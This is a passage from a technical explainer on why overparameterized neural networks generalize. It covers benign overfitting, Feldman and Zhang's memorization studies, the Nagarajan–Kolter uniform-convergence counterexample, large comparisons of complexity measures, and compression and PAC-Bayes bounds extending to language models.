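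In the table, the error from noise almost disappears at $g = 10$, but so does most of the signal. An exact fit is harmless only if the model's predictions on new inputs keep the signal and almost none of the noise. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when this happens for the smallest-norm solution.

Their answer depends on how much the inputs vary in different directions. A direction here is a weighted combination of features, and it is strong if inputs vary a lot along it and weak if they vary little. Overfitting is benign, meaning that the excess error is close to zero despite an exact fit to noisy labels, under these conditions:

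- The total variance over all directions, measured against that of the strongest one, is small compared with the number of examples.
- The number of strong directions, $k$, is also small compared with the number of examples.
- The number of weak directions is much larger than the number of examples, and their variances are not too unequal.

Up to constant factors, the error from fitting noise is then

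$$s^2\left(\frac{k}{n} + \frac{n}{R}\right), \qquad R = \frac{\left(\sum_{\text{weak}} \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_{\text{weak}} \lambda_i^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the inputs along direction $i$. If all the weak directions have equal variance, $R$ is simply how many there are.

Suppose we have 10,000 examples, ten strong directions with variance 1, and a million weak ones with variance 0.0001. The formula gives $0.001 + 0.01$, so fitting all the noise adds about 1% of the noise variance to the error, up to the constants. The total variance is only 110, so 10,000 examples are enough to recover a signal that lies in the strong directions.

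The weak directions in effect give each training example its own faint tag. With a million weak directions, the tags of any two examples have almost nothing in common. The model can fit a mislabelled example by responding to its tag, which barely changes the model's answers on new inputs because their tags are different. With only a few weak directions, the tags would overlap, and fitting the mislabelled example would also change the answers on new inputs.

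Bartlett and colleagues show that if the inputs vary in infinitely many directions and the variances stay fixed as the dataset grows, benign overfitting requires the variances to shrink from one direction to the next at a very particular rate, just fast enough for their sum to remain finite. Benign overfitting is much easier to get when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples, and all the inputs contain a little noise. The result also assumes that a linear rule gives the true average answer for every input. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that when this assumption fails, the smallest-norm fit generally does not approach the best possible linear rule, even with unlimited data.

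A given deep network may not meet these conditions. As Zhang and colleagues corrupted more labels in their random-label experiment, networks that fit the labels exactly did steadily worse on test images.

### Low average error, with mistakes close by

Memorized noise can change where the errors are even when it barely changes the average error. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) studies how memorized noise affects adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has slightly altered to make the model get them wrong. The adversarial error is the share of inputs for which such an alteration exists within a given distance.

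The least damaging way a classifier could memorize noise is to be wrong only on the mislabelled training inputs. Its average error would be essentially zero, since a new input almost never exactly matches a training input. But if the training set is large, nearly every input has a mislabelled neighbour, and anyone who could change the input to match that neighbour would cause a mistake.

Sanyal and colleagues formalized this as a theorem. Suppose that the inputs fall into 100 equally probable clusters, each lying within a ball of radius $\rho$ and containing a single class, and that 1% of the training labels are flipped at random. With 76,000 training examples, a cluster contains 7.6 mislabelled examples on average, and the chance that a particular cluster has none is about 1 in 2,000. So with at least 95% probability, every cluster contains at least one. A change of at most $2\rho$ can then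 turn any input into a mislabelled training example, because two points in the same ball are at most that far apart. Every classifier that fits the training set exactly gets that example wrong, so its adversarial error at distance $2\rho$ is 100%.

Whether this matters in practice depends on $\rho$. If the clusters are wide, a change of size $2\rho$ might be obvious, but a smaller change is enough when the inputs cluster more tightly.

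In experiments on MNIST, Sanyal and colleagues found that the adversarial error of networks with zero training error rose with the amount of label noise. They also found wrong labels in the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets, so networks train on some label noise even when nobody adds it. But networks are far more vulnerable to adversarial examples than memorized noise alone would make them, and removing the wrong labels is not enough to make them robust.

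A model that can't fit label noise may be more robust to small changes in its inputs than one that can. Sanyal and colleagues constructed a problem in which one class of functions is too rigid to fit random label errors. The best function in that class makes mistakes on the training set but none on new inputs, even when they are slightly altered. A more flexible class contains functions that fit every training label and also make no mistakes on unaltered inputs, so an ordinary test set would not distinguish them from the rigid solution. But every function in the flexible class that fits the training labels exactly has an adversarial error of at least 10%, meaning that small alterations can cause mistakes on at least 10% of inputs.

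### Why memorizing rare examples can help

The theory of benign overfitting doesn't explain why anyone should want an exact fit despite this risk. Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang point out that wherever the theory shows an exact fit doing well, some standard method that doesn't fit the noise does equally well.

Feldman proposed a reason in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). A class such as "bird" consists of many subpopulations, such as particular species in particular poses. A few are common, but a great many are rare, and these rare subpopulations, called the long tail, together make up a noticeable share of all photographs. Many of them will appear exactly once in a training set, and that one example is all the information the learner has about them.

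A learning algorithm often cannot determine from the training data alone whether an odd-looking example is the only representative of a rare subpopulation or is mislabeled. Memorizing its label helps with every future input from that subpopulation if the label is correct, and does little harm to average accuracy if it is wrong, because few future inputs resemble the example. If most labels are correct, memorizing both kinds of example improves average accuracy. In one of Feldman's calculations, about 17% of the training examples are the only representatives of their subpopulations. An algorithm that does not fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimal error of around 15%.

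Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, set out to test this on real images. They define the memorization score of training example $i$, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, as

$$\text{mem}(i) = P\big(h(x_i) = y_i \mid \text{trained with } i\big) - P\big(h(x_i) = y_i \mid \text{trained without } i\big)$$

where $h$ is the trained network and the probability is over the randomness of training. If a network always gives an image its training label after seeing the pair, but only 20% of the time otherwise, the score is 0.8. A typical image scores close to 0, because the other examples are enough to predict its label. The influence of a training example on a test image is the same difference, calculated for the test image instead.

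Leaving out one example at a time would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the training set. For each image, about 2,800 of these networks had trained on it and 1,200 had not, so they could use the same 4,000 networks to compare the two groups for every image. They trained another 4,000 networks on MNIST and 2,000 on ImageNet.

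On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6 points. The high-scoring images therefore helped accuracy more than random ones did, even though they included most of the mislabelled and ambiguous images.

Next, they looked for pairs in which a memorized training image raised accuracy on a particular test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points:

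| Dataset | Pairs found | Test images in them | Share of the test set | Test images with only one such training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test images depended on a single training image, as the theory predicts. Feldman and Zhang then trained new networks without the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs. Overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop. They had identified in advance where the extra errors would occur, which is rare in this field, but doing so required thousands of networks and the labelled test images.

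Part of the benefit of memorization comes from flaws in the datasets. When the influence was above 40 percentage points, the training and test images were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicates. Memorizing such images raises test accuracy but might help much less in use. More than 80% of the influences were below 40 points, and in those pairs the images usually looked very similar but did not come from the same series.

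Researchers also disagree about whether memorization is necessary. The dropout results of Arpit and colleagues suggest that it is not, but Feldman and Zhang reply that the regularized networks in that study still memorized many random labels and fitted the real training data almost perfectly. *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (2023) notes that Feldman proved only a lower bound on the error of algorithms that leave examples unfitted, and argues that an algorithm can achieve the lowest possible error without memorizing noisy rare examples.

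Rare examples are also hard to tell from wrong ones when people train networks to resist adversarial examples. Sanyal and colleagues inspected every training image that such networks got wrong, and found that some had wrong labels while others were correctly labelled but unusual. Failing to fit the unusual images partly explains why robust training lowers accuracy on unaltered images, since test sets contain unusual images too. Feldman and Zhang expect any technique that limits memorization, including model compression and some privacy protections, to lower accuracy most on groups with few training examples.

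## Do complexity measures track the real gap?

The random-label experiment did not rule out explanations of the generalization gap that use the trained parameters. Theorists therefore looked for a complexity measure, a property of the trained network that is small when the network has learned a real pattern and large when it has memorized its training set.

### Norms, distances and margins

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved one of the best-known bounds of this kind, and *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017) contains a similar one. Both use these quantities:

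- The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its table of parameters can stretch an input. The product of the spectral norms of all the layers limits how strongly the output can react to a change in the input.
- The distance from initialization is how far training has moved the parameters from their random starting values.
- The margin on an example is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class.

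A large margin suggests that the network would still get the example right if its parameters were slightly different. But the margin means little by itself, because doubling the parameters of the last layer doubles every margin without changing any answers. It also doubles that layer's spectral norm, so the bounds use the margin relative to the product of the layers' spectral norms.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds have the form

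$$\text{gap} \le \frac{\text{complexity}}{\gamma\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\gamma$ is a margin that we choose. The training error in these bounds counts every example with a margin below $\gamma$ as a mistake. In the PAC-Bayesian version, the complexity is

$$B\,d\sqrt{h}\;(s_1 s_2 \cdots s_d)\;\sqrt{\left(\frac{r_1}{s_1}\right)^2 + \dots + \left(\frac{r_d}{s_d}\right)^2}$$

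for a network with $d$ layers of $h$ units and inputs of length at most $B$. Here $s_k$ is the spectral norm of layer $k$ after training, and $r_k$ is how far training has moved that layer's parameters, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squared changes.

These bounds are vacuous for realistic networks. Their defenders usually reply that the constants are loose and that a bound can still show what makes the gap larger or smaller.

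### Bounds that rise as data are added

The gap should shrink when a network gets more training data, so a good bound should shrink too. To check this, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer fully connected networks with 1,024 units per layer on different numbers of MNIST digits. To make the runs comparable, they used one example per step and stopped each run when 99% of the training digits had a margin of at least 10.

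As $n$ grew, the test error fell in proportion to $n^{-0.43}$, while both 2017 bounds rose at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. A tenfold increase in data therefore divided the test error by about 2.7 and multiplied each bound by about 4.8 or more.

The bounds rose because the complexity grew faster than $\sqrt{n}$. The product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to $n$, and the distance from initialization grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$. Measuring the distance from a better reference point would not have helped much. When Nagarajan and Kolter trained two networks from the same initialization on separate datasets, the distance between the trained networks also grew with $n$.

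Older bounds based on parameter count at least shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The newer bounds replaced the parameter count with norms, which turned out to depend on the amount of data. This problem was less severe with larger batches, but a larger $\gamma$ did not remove it.

### A classifier that generalizes and a bound that fails

Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that the problem was uniform convergence itself, not the choice of norm. They tested this on a linear classifier simple enough to analyse exactly. The version here uses rounder numbers than theirs.

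The training set has 1,000 examples from two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$. Each input has one signal feature and a million noise features. The signal feature equals the label times $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.0316. The noise features are independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero, and their squares add up to about 2 for each input. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and outputs the sign of the sum. All weights start at zero. After a single gradient step, each weight equals the sum, over the training examples, of its feature times the label.

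A point's score is the classifier's total times the correct label, so a positive score means a correct answer. The signal weight is 1,000 × 0.0316 = 31.6, so the signal adds 31.6 × 0.0316 = 1 to every point's score. The noise weights are the sum of all the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. That sum includes a training point's own noise vector, which adds its squared length, 2, to the point's score. The other examples' noise vectors are unrelated to that vector and nearly cancel out, leaving a random contribution with a standard deviation of about 0.06.

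| Point | From the signal | From its own noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training point | 1 | 2 | about 3 |
| The same point with its noise reversed | 1 | −2 | about −1 |
| New point | 1 | 0 | 1 ± 0.06 |

The classifier gets a new point wrong only if the random contribution falls below −1, which is about 16 standard deviations from its average. Its true error is therefore practically zero, and so is its training error. But if we reverse the noise in every training example and leave the signals and labels alone, it gets all 1,000 wrong. Nagarajan and Kolter used a signal contribution of 4 and a squared noise length of 32, which gives scores of about 36 for the training examples, −28 for the same examples with reversed noise, and 4 for new points.

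The bell curve is symmetric, so the reversed dataset is exactly as likely to occur as the original, and it is unlucky only for the classifier trained on the original.

A guarantee for one fixed function can exclude that function's unlucky datasets, as long as they are rare. A uniform convergence guarantee must exclude the same datasets for every function. If the guarantee must hold with 75% probability, we can exclude datasets with a total probability of up to 25%. A random training set then has at most a 25% chance of being excluded, and so does its reversed copy, so at least half the time neither is excluded. In those cases, the classifier trained on the original set has a true error near zero but an error of 100% on the reversed copy. Since the reversed copy is not excluded, the bound must cover the gap between these two errors, which is close to 100%.

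Restricting the class of functions doesn't help, because the proof relies only on the classifiers that this training procedure produces on the datasets we have kept. Practically all of these classifiers have a true error near zero. Giving each classifier its own bound, as the spectral bounds do, doesn't help either, because most of these classifiers have an unlucky dataset among those we have kept.

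The usual norm-based bound fails here in the same way as the bounds on MNIST. It is proportional to the norm of the weights divided by the product of the margin and $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples. The norm also grows as $\sqrt{n}$, so the bound stays constant as $n$ increases.

### Two spheres

Nagarajan and Kolter tested whether a network trained in the ordinary way could behave like this. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units to classify points by which of two concentric spheres they lie on. The spheres are in 1,000 dimensions and have radii 1 and 1.1. As the number of training points $n$ grew from 4,096 to 65,536, the test error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

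They then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and swapped its label to match. The points are spread evenly over both spheres, so the new dataset is again just as likely as the original. The network got every one of these points wrong, even when there were more than 60,000.

Pictures of the network's decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes, show why. Near a typical new point, the boundary correctly runs between the two spheres. Near a training point, it bulges inwards or outwards so far that the network misclassifies the nearest part of the other sphere. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks generally learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many tiny irregularities around the training data. These irregularities hardly affect average error, but they are enough to make uniform convergence fail.

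### What the counterexample leaves open

The proof applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between training error and true error in both directions. A guarantee needs only a one-sided bound, which limits how far the true error can exceed the training error. The reversed dataset would not contradict such a bound, because it makes the classifier look worse than it is. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this but note that existing techniques produce two-sided bounds. They also show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually stated in one-sided form, are nearly vacuous in their examples.

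The construction also limits the theorem, because the signal in each linear example is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The signal weakens as the training set grows, so the theorem describes a different problem for each $n$. Nagarajan adds that uniform convergence might still work when training includes explicit regularization, such as weight decay.

Deleting the noise weights would leave a classifier with a single parameter and a small, useful bound. But the theorem rules out extending that bound to the original classifier. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that some of the stronger bounds for deep networks may work for a similar reason, since they apply to networks compressed or otherwise modified after training.

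They recommend looking at algorithmic stability instead. In the linear example, leaving out one training example lowers that example's score from about 3 to about 1, which is still positive, so the classifier still gets it right. We can therefore show that the classifier generalizes by measuring how much it depends on each example, without considering what it does on reversed datasets. The measure of stability must take the actual data into account, because the random-label experiment rules out uniform stability as an explanation.

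Chatterjee and Zielinski consider the counterexample a strong argument that no method based on uniform convergence is likely to explain why networks generalize, and they base their explanation on stability. If the gradients of many examples move a parameter in the same direction during gradient descent, they add up and the parameter moves a long way, and removing any one example would not prevent this. If only one example's gradient moves the parameter, averaging it with the others dilutes its effect.

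They illustrate this with a linear model that has six features and four training examples. Each example has its own feature, and in one version of the data all four also share the sixth. The average gradient is then four times as large for the shared feature as for each individual one, so training ends with a weight of 0.8 on the shared feature and 0.2 on each individual one. On a fifth example whose correct answer is −1, the model predicts −0.8. Without the shared feature, training fits each example separately and the model predicts 0 on the fifth.

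Stability arguments also have limited precision. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Liu and Lu, 2020) proves that, apart from logarithmic factors, the best general stability-based guarantee for an algorithm with stability $\beta$ and losses of at most $L$ is of order $\beta + L/\sqrt{n}$. The $1/\sqrt{n}$ term remains even if the algorithm is perfectly stable.

Others, such as Andrew Gordon Wilson, see no need for a new theory. Also, the counterexample shows only that two-sided uniform convergence fails on particular constructed problems, which is a narrower result than the paper's title might suggest. A complexity measure can still rank networks correctly even if the bound it comes from is vacuous.

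### Ranking thousands of networks

Most papers that proposed a measure had tested it on only a few networks. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared about 40 measures on the same large collection of networks. They used three options for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate (the step size of gradient descent), depth, width, weight decay and optimizer (the exact rule for updating the parameters). They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 2,187 combinations. With repeated runs and a second dataset of photographed house numbers, SVHN, they trained more than 10,000 networks. They stopped training at the same loss each time, because otherwise the training loss alone would have helped to predict which networks generalized better.

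They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation. For every pair of networks, they checked whether the one with the higher complexity also had the larger gap:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked correctly} - \text{pairs ranked wrongly}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A perfect measure scores 1, a useless one scores about 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1.

A complexity measure can score well just by tracking one important setting. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that tracked a network's depth and was otherwise random would have $\tau = 0.362$. They therefore also computed correlations among networks that differed in only one setting, averaged them for each setting, and then averaged over all seven settings. This final average, which they call $\Psi$, is only 0.11 for the depth-tracking measure.

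| Measure | $\tau$ | $\Psi$ |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance from initialization | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Norm of the parameters | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Inverse of the margin | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| Variance of the gradients at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| PAC-Bayes measure | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Worst-case sharpness | 0.400 | 0.398 |
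| Worst-case sharpness, scaled to each parameter | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| True gap plus random noise of 2 percentage points | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The spectral bound did worst of these. Its $\tau$ means that it ranked about 77% of pairs in the wrong order, and it was negatively correlated with the gap for all seven settings. Depth was the largest problem, because deeper networks had larger spectral complexity but smaller gaps. Dropout was a problem for several norms, because more dropout usually shrank the gap but increased the norms.

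The path norm, which combines the products of parameters along every route from input to output, did better than the other norms. The best measures were based on sharpness, which is how sensitive the training error is to changes in the parameters. Worst-case sharpness is based on the smallest change to the parameters that raises the training error to 10%, while the PAC-Bayes measure uses random changes.

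The winning measure scales the change to each parameter by that parameter's size, so that small parameters don't change sign. It ranked about 74% of all pairs correctly. It scored higher on $\Psi$ than the true gap with 2 points of random noise added, but much lower on $\tau$.

These were small convolutional networks trained without data augmentation. Jiang and colleagues also caution that their scores are only a small step towards showing that a measure captures what makes the gap small.

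### Why an average can mislead

The main objection to the scores of Jiang and colleagues in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) is that averages can hide consistent failures. A measure could be right about 19 kinds of change to a network and always wrong about the 20th, and its average would still look excellent, though nobody could rely on it as a general explanation. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore judged each measure by its worst case.

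They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with different widths, depths, learning rates and training-set sizes. Each test case compared two settings that differed in one respect, such as two layers against three, with ten random starts for each setting. For every pair of networks, they checked whether each measure correctly predicted which had the larger gap, leaving out differences too small to distinguish from noise. This gave about 1.6 million comparisons for 24 measures. Every measure had at least one test case in which it was wrong every time.

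The failures depended on what had changed:

- Most measures correctly fell when the training set grew. Some norm-based bounds rose instead, mostly for shallow, narrow networks, so the failure that Nagarajan and Kolter found on MNIST is real but not universal.
- Most measures failed in most of the test cases that changed the depth. A PAC-Bayes measure scaled to each parameter's size, a close relative of the earlier winner, did well on the step from three layers to four but failed completely from four to five.
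- Changing the width barely changed the gap. Only 328 of 4,000 test cases showed a difference larger than the noise, and every measure had a worst-case error close to 100% on these.
- When the learning rate changed, norm-based measures did better than the others.

The two studies agree that the path norm and some PAC-Bayes measures do well on average and that spectral measures do badly. They disagree about depth. On CIFAR-10, Dziugaite and colleagues found no measure that did much better than chance on average when depth changed, whereas several had done well for Jiang and colleagues. The studies used different networks, though, and most of those in the earlier study had used dropout.

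Dziugaite and colleagues use a linear classifier to explain how a measure can track the gap without causing it. Multiplying all the classifier's weights by ten leaves every answer the same, so the true error can't depend on the size of the weights. Yet some valid bounds grow with that size. These bounds can be informative because the data and the training method together determine both the weights and the error. Changing the weights in another way can break this connection.

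### How well the better measures held up

If a change to training hardly affects test error, a good complexity measure shouldn't change much either. Zhang and Louis (2025) tested this in *Position* with ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes.

The first measure tested was the path norm. With stochastic gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.01, it started at around 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter, and the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and did not consistently rise or fall. With Adam's learning rate lowered to 0.001, it started above 100,000 again and fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew. The test error was similar in all three cases.

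The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted every training example. With Adam at the higher learning rate, it kept rising while the test error stayed in a similar range. One plausible reason is that training can keep increasing the network's scores without changing which class scores highest.

The PAC-Bayes measure from the earlier comparison was much less sensitive to the choice of optimizer. But when Zhang and Louis calculated it for networks trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, it had nearly the same value for all three datasets, even though the test errors differ widely and fall at different rates as data are added.

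A bound that doesn't use the trained parameters did better. It is based on the probability that a network with random parameters fits the training labels. If this probability is relatively high, the labels follow a pattern that the architecture represents easily. The bound was non-vacuous, put the three datasets in the right order of difficulty, and rose smoothly as Zhang and Louis corrupted more labels. However, it is the same for every optimizer, so it can't account for differences that training makes. Zhang and Louis also calculated it with an approximation that ignores how networks learn new features.

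### A theorem about what no bound can do

There is a limit to how far better proofs can fix these failures. Gastpar and colleagues call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every training algorithm and every source of data. They proved that no bound calculated only from the training set and the trained function can be uniformly tight for an overparameterized model.

The argument compares two situations that look identical from the training data. Suppose there are 1,000 possible images, all equally likely, and a class of functions that can label them in every possible way. Someone picks the true labelling at random and draws 500 training examples. In the first, the algorithm ignores the data and always returns the same function, which happens to match the true labelling, so its true error is zero. In the second, the algorithm picks a random function that fits the training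 examples. That function mislabels about half of the images outside the training set, so its true error is about 25% or more.

In both situations we have a training set and a function that fits it perfectly, and any given pair of training set and function is as likely in one situation as in the other. A formula that uses only the training set and the function must give the same answer in both situations, so it is off by at least about 12.5 percentage points in one of them. The theorem extends this result to many combinations of algorithms and data sources.

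In this example, knowing the algorithm would tell us which situation we were in. But Gastpar and colleagues also proved a limit for bounds that use a complete description of the algorithm. An overparameterized model can't learn every possible rule from the available data, so an algorithm that learns some rules well must fail on others. Some of the rules it fails on can produce training sets that look like those from the rules it learns, and nobody can be sure which kind of rule produced such a training set. So if the class of rules is rich enough, an algorithm can't both learn well and have a bound that is tight for every data source.

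Their examples include parity functions, which depend on whether the number of ones among some of the input bits is odd or even. Any two parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learner that outputs the wrong one has a true error of 50%. For a related problem with 11 classes, the true error is either zero or about 91%. They prove that, for a natural family of algorithms on this problem, no estimate can be within about 45 percentage points of the true error more than 60% of the time, while guessing randomly between the two values would succeed half the time. Neural networks can represent parity functions, and some specially designed ones can learn some of them by gradient descent. It is unclear how much these problems resemble photographs or text.

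The theorems still allow a bound to be tight for a particular combination of algorithm and data. Gastpar and colleagues recommend stating which data sources or algorithms a proposed bound is meant for. They acknowledge other possible readings, including that uniform tightness isn't important because one can always calculate a bound for a particular trained network and compare it with the test error.

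## Bounds that give a usable number, from digit recognition to language models

Since 2017, several groups have calculated non-vacuous bounds for particular networks trained on photographs or text. The theorems of Gastpar and colleagues allow such bounds. Most of them depend on the number of bits needed to encode the trained network, which can be far fewer than its parameter count suggests.

### The price of a network in bits

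The bound for a finite class adds the same penalty to every function in it. We can instead give simple functions a small penalty and complicated ones a large penalty, as long as we choose the penalties before seeing the data.

Take a code that writes every possible network as a string of zeros and ones, with no string forming the start of another. Let $K$ be the number of bits it uses for a given network. If we toss a fair coin until the tosses spell out some network's string, the chance of getting that particular network is $2^{-K}$, and these chances can't add up to more than 1. We can therefore divide the total risk $\delta$ among the networks by allowing each a risk of $\delta\,2^{-K}$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a single network looks better on the training set than it is, by $\varepsilon$ or more, is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to the network's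 share of the risk gives

$$e^{-2n\varepsilon^2} = \delta\,2^{-K} \quad\text{and so}\quad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network then satisfies

$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The argument holds for any training method. Andrew Gordon Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* explains that you can compute the bound by training a network with any optimizer, measuring its training error and the size of the file that stores it, and putting both numbers into the formula. An ordinary file needs a few extra bits to mark where it ends.

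With 50,000 training images and 32 bits per parameter, the small Inception network from the random-label experiment gets a penalty of about 19, or 1,900 percentage points, no better than the finite-class bound gave. If someone could compress the network to 8,000 bits, the penalty at $\delta = 0.05$ would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{8{,}000 \times 0.693 + 3.0}{100{,}000}} \approx 0.24$$

A compressed network with 5% training error would then have a true error of at most about 29%. That margin of about 24 points is far wider than the 1.36-point margin from 10,000 test images, but the bound is still well below the 90% error of guessing among ten classes. Even with no training errors, the bound beats guessing only if the network takes fewer than about 117,000 bits, which is 0.07 bits per parameter.

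To reach such small sizes, people usually train only a short list of numbers. A fixed random table converts this list into changes to all the network's parameters, which start from fixed values. They then round each number on the list to one of a few levels (quantization) and give the most common levels the shortest strings. The random table doesn't add to the compressed size because it is part of the code. We must choose the code before seeing the training data, since otherwise we could assign the finished network the string "1".

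Unlike the VC dimension, code length distinguishes true labels from random ones. There are $10^{50{,}000}$ ways to put ten labels on 50,000 images, but only about $2^K$ networks with a code length of $K$ bits. A network that fits a typical random labelling therefore needs about 166,000 bits, however well it is compressed. Its penalty is then above 100 points, as it should be for a network that does no better than chance on new images.

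### PAC-Bayes

A code has to specify one exact network, even when many slightly different networks would do equally well. PAC-Bayes is a version of the bound for a whole distribution of networks, $Q$. For example, $Q$ might be a trained network with random noise added to every parameter. Before seeing the data, we choose another distribution, $P$, called the prior, such as random noise around the network's starting values. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, use this form of the theorem:

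$$\text{average true error} \le \text{average training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Both averages are over networks drawn from $Q$. The KL divergence is the average of $\ln(Q(h)/P(h))$ over the same networks $h$, and it is zero when $Q$ and $P$ are the same. If $Q$ puts all its probability on one network, and $P$ gives that network a probability of $2^{-K}$, the KL divergence is $K \ln 2$, and the bound reduces to the code-length bound with a slightly larger logarithm.

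The saving can be large. Suppose that under $P$ each parameter of the small Inception network varies around its starting value with a standard deviation of 1. Under $Q$ it varies just as much, but training has moved its average by 0.1. Each parameter then adds $0.1^2/2 = 0.005$ to the KL divergence. All 1,649,402 together add about 8,250, and the penalty is 0.29. But the bound is low only if the network still classifies images well with noise ten times larger than the changes that training made. PAC-Bayes therefore gives lower bounds for networks that tolerate random changes to their parameters. Some of the better complexity measures in the rankings of Jiang and colleagues are based on the same property.

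### From digits to text

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy showed in 2017 that PAC-Bayes could give non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples. Wilson notes that their bounds were non-vacuous on MNIST digits with the usual labels but vacuous when the labels were noisy. Wenda Zhou and colleagues then combined PAC-Bayes with compression and extended the approach to ImageNet. By 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues could guarantee with 95% confidence that a network with millions of parameters misclassifies at most 16.6% of CIFAR-10 images.

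Bounds for language models needed further work. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. Hoeffding's inequality requires the loss to have a maximum, but this loss has none, because the model can give the right token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. The tokens in a document also depend on one another, so they don't count as independent examples.

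In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues dealt with the first problem by smoothing, which means mixing the model's probabilities with a small share of uniform guessing. They dealt with the second by counting whole documents as examples. This produced the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models. However, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so the bound requires compressing the model more than 100 times, which severely degrades it. The guarantee therefore covered a compressed version much worse than any model people would want to use.

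### Bounds that tighten with scale

Finzi and colleagues follow another paper by Lotfi's group in counting each token, rather than each document, as a training example. They keep the contexts in the training data fixed and ask what the average loss would be if the next token after each context were drawn again. The models they study are trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computing, so counting tokens gives them far more examples than parameters.

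Their bound applies to a quantized and smoothed copy of the model. It adds four terms to the original model's training loss:

$$C\ln V + \sqrt{2C} + \text{quantization gap} + \Sigma\sqrt{C}, \qquad C \approx \frac{\text{parameters}}{\text{tokens}} \times b \ln 2$$

where $V$ is the number of possible tokens, $b$ is the number of bits per parameter after quantization, and $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. Finzi and colleagues give typical sizes for $V = 50{,}000$ and $b = 3$:

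| Term | What it pays for | Nats per token | Shrinks in larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C\ln V$ | Describing the parameters | 1.2 | No |
| $\sqrt{2C}$ | Smoothing | 0.5 | No |
| Quantization gap | Rounding the parameters | 0.1 | Yes |
| $\Sigma\sqrt{C}$ | Variation in the loss | 0.03 | Yes |

The total is about 1.8 nats. The training loss is around 2 nats, so the bound is about 3.8, compared with about 11 for random guessing. In models that see each token only about once, the measured difference between training and test loss is tiny, so nearly all of the 1.8 nats is slack. Under the bound, the copy could give correct tokens only about one sixth of the probability that the original gives them in training.

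They calculated the bound with 4-bit parameters and 99% confidence for Pythia, a family of openly available models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They left out the largest because it did not quantize properly. The bound fell as the models grew, but its two largest terms stayed constant, so most of the improvement came from the lower training loss.

A second calculation gives a stronger reason to expect the gap to shrink with scale. In this calculation, a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits each token using a code based on the current network, and both then train their networks on that token. By the end, the receiver has the whole dataset and the trained network. The total message length is the sum of the losses during training. Subtracting the length of the same data coded with the finished network leaves an estimate of the information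 in that network.

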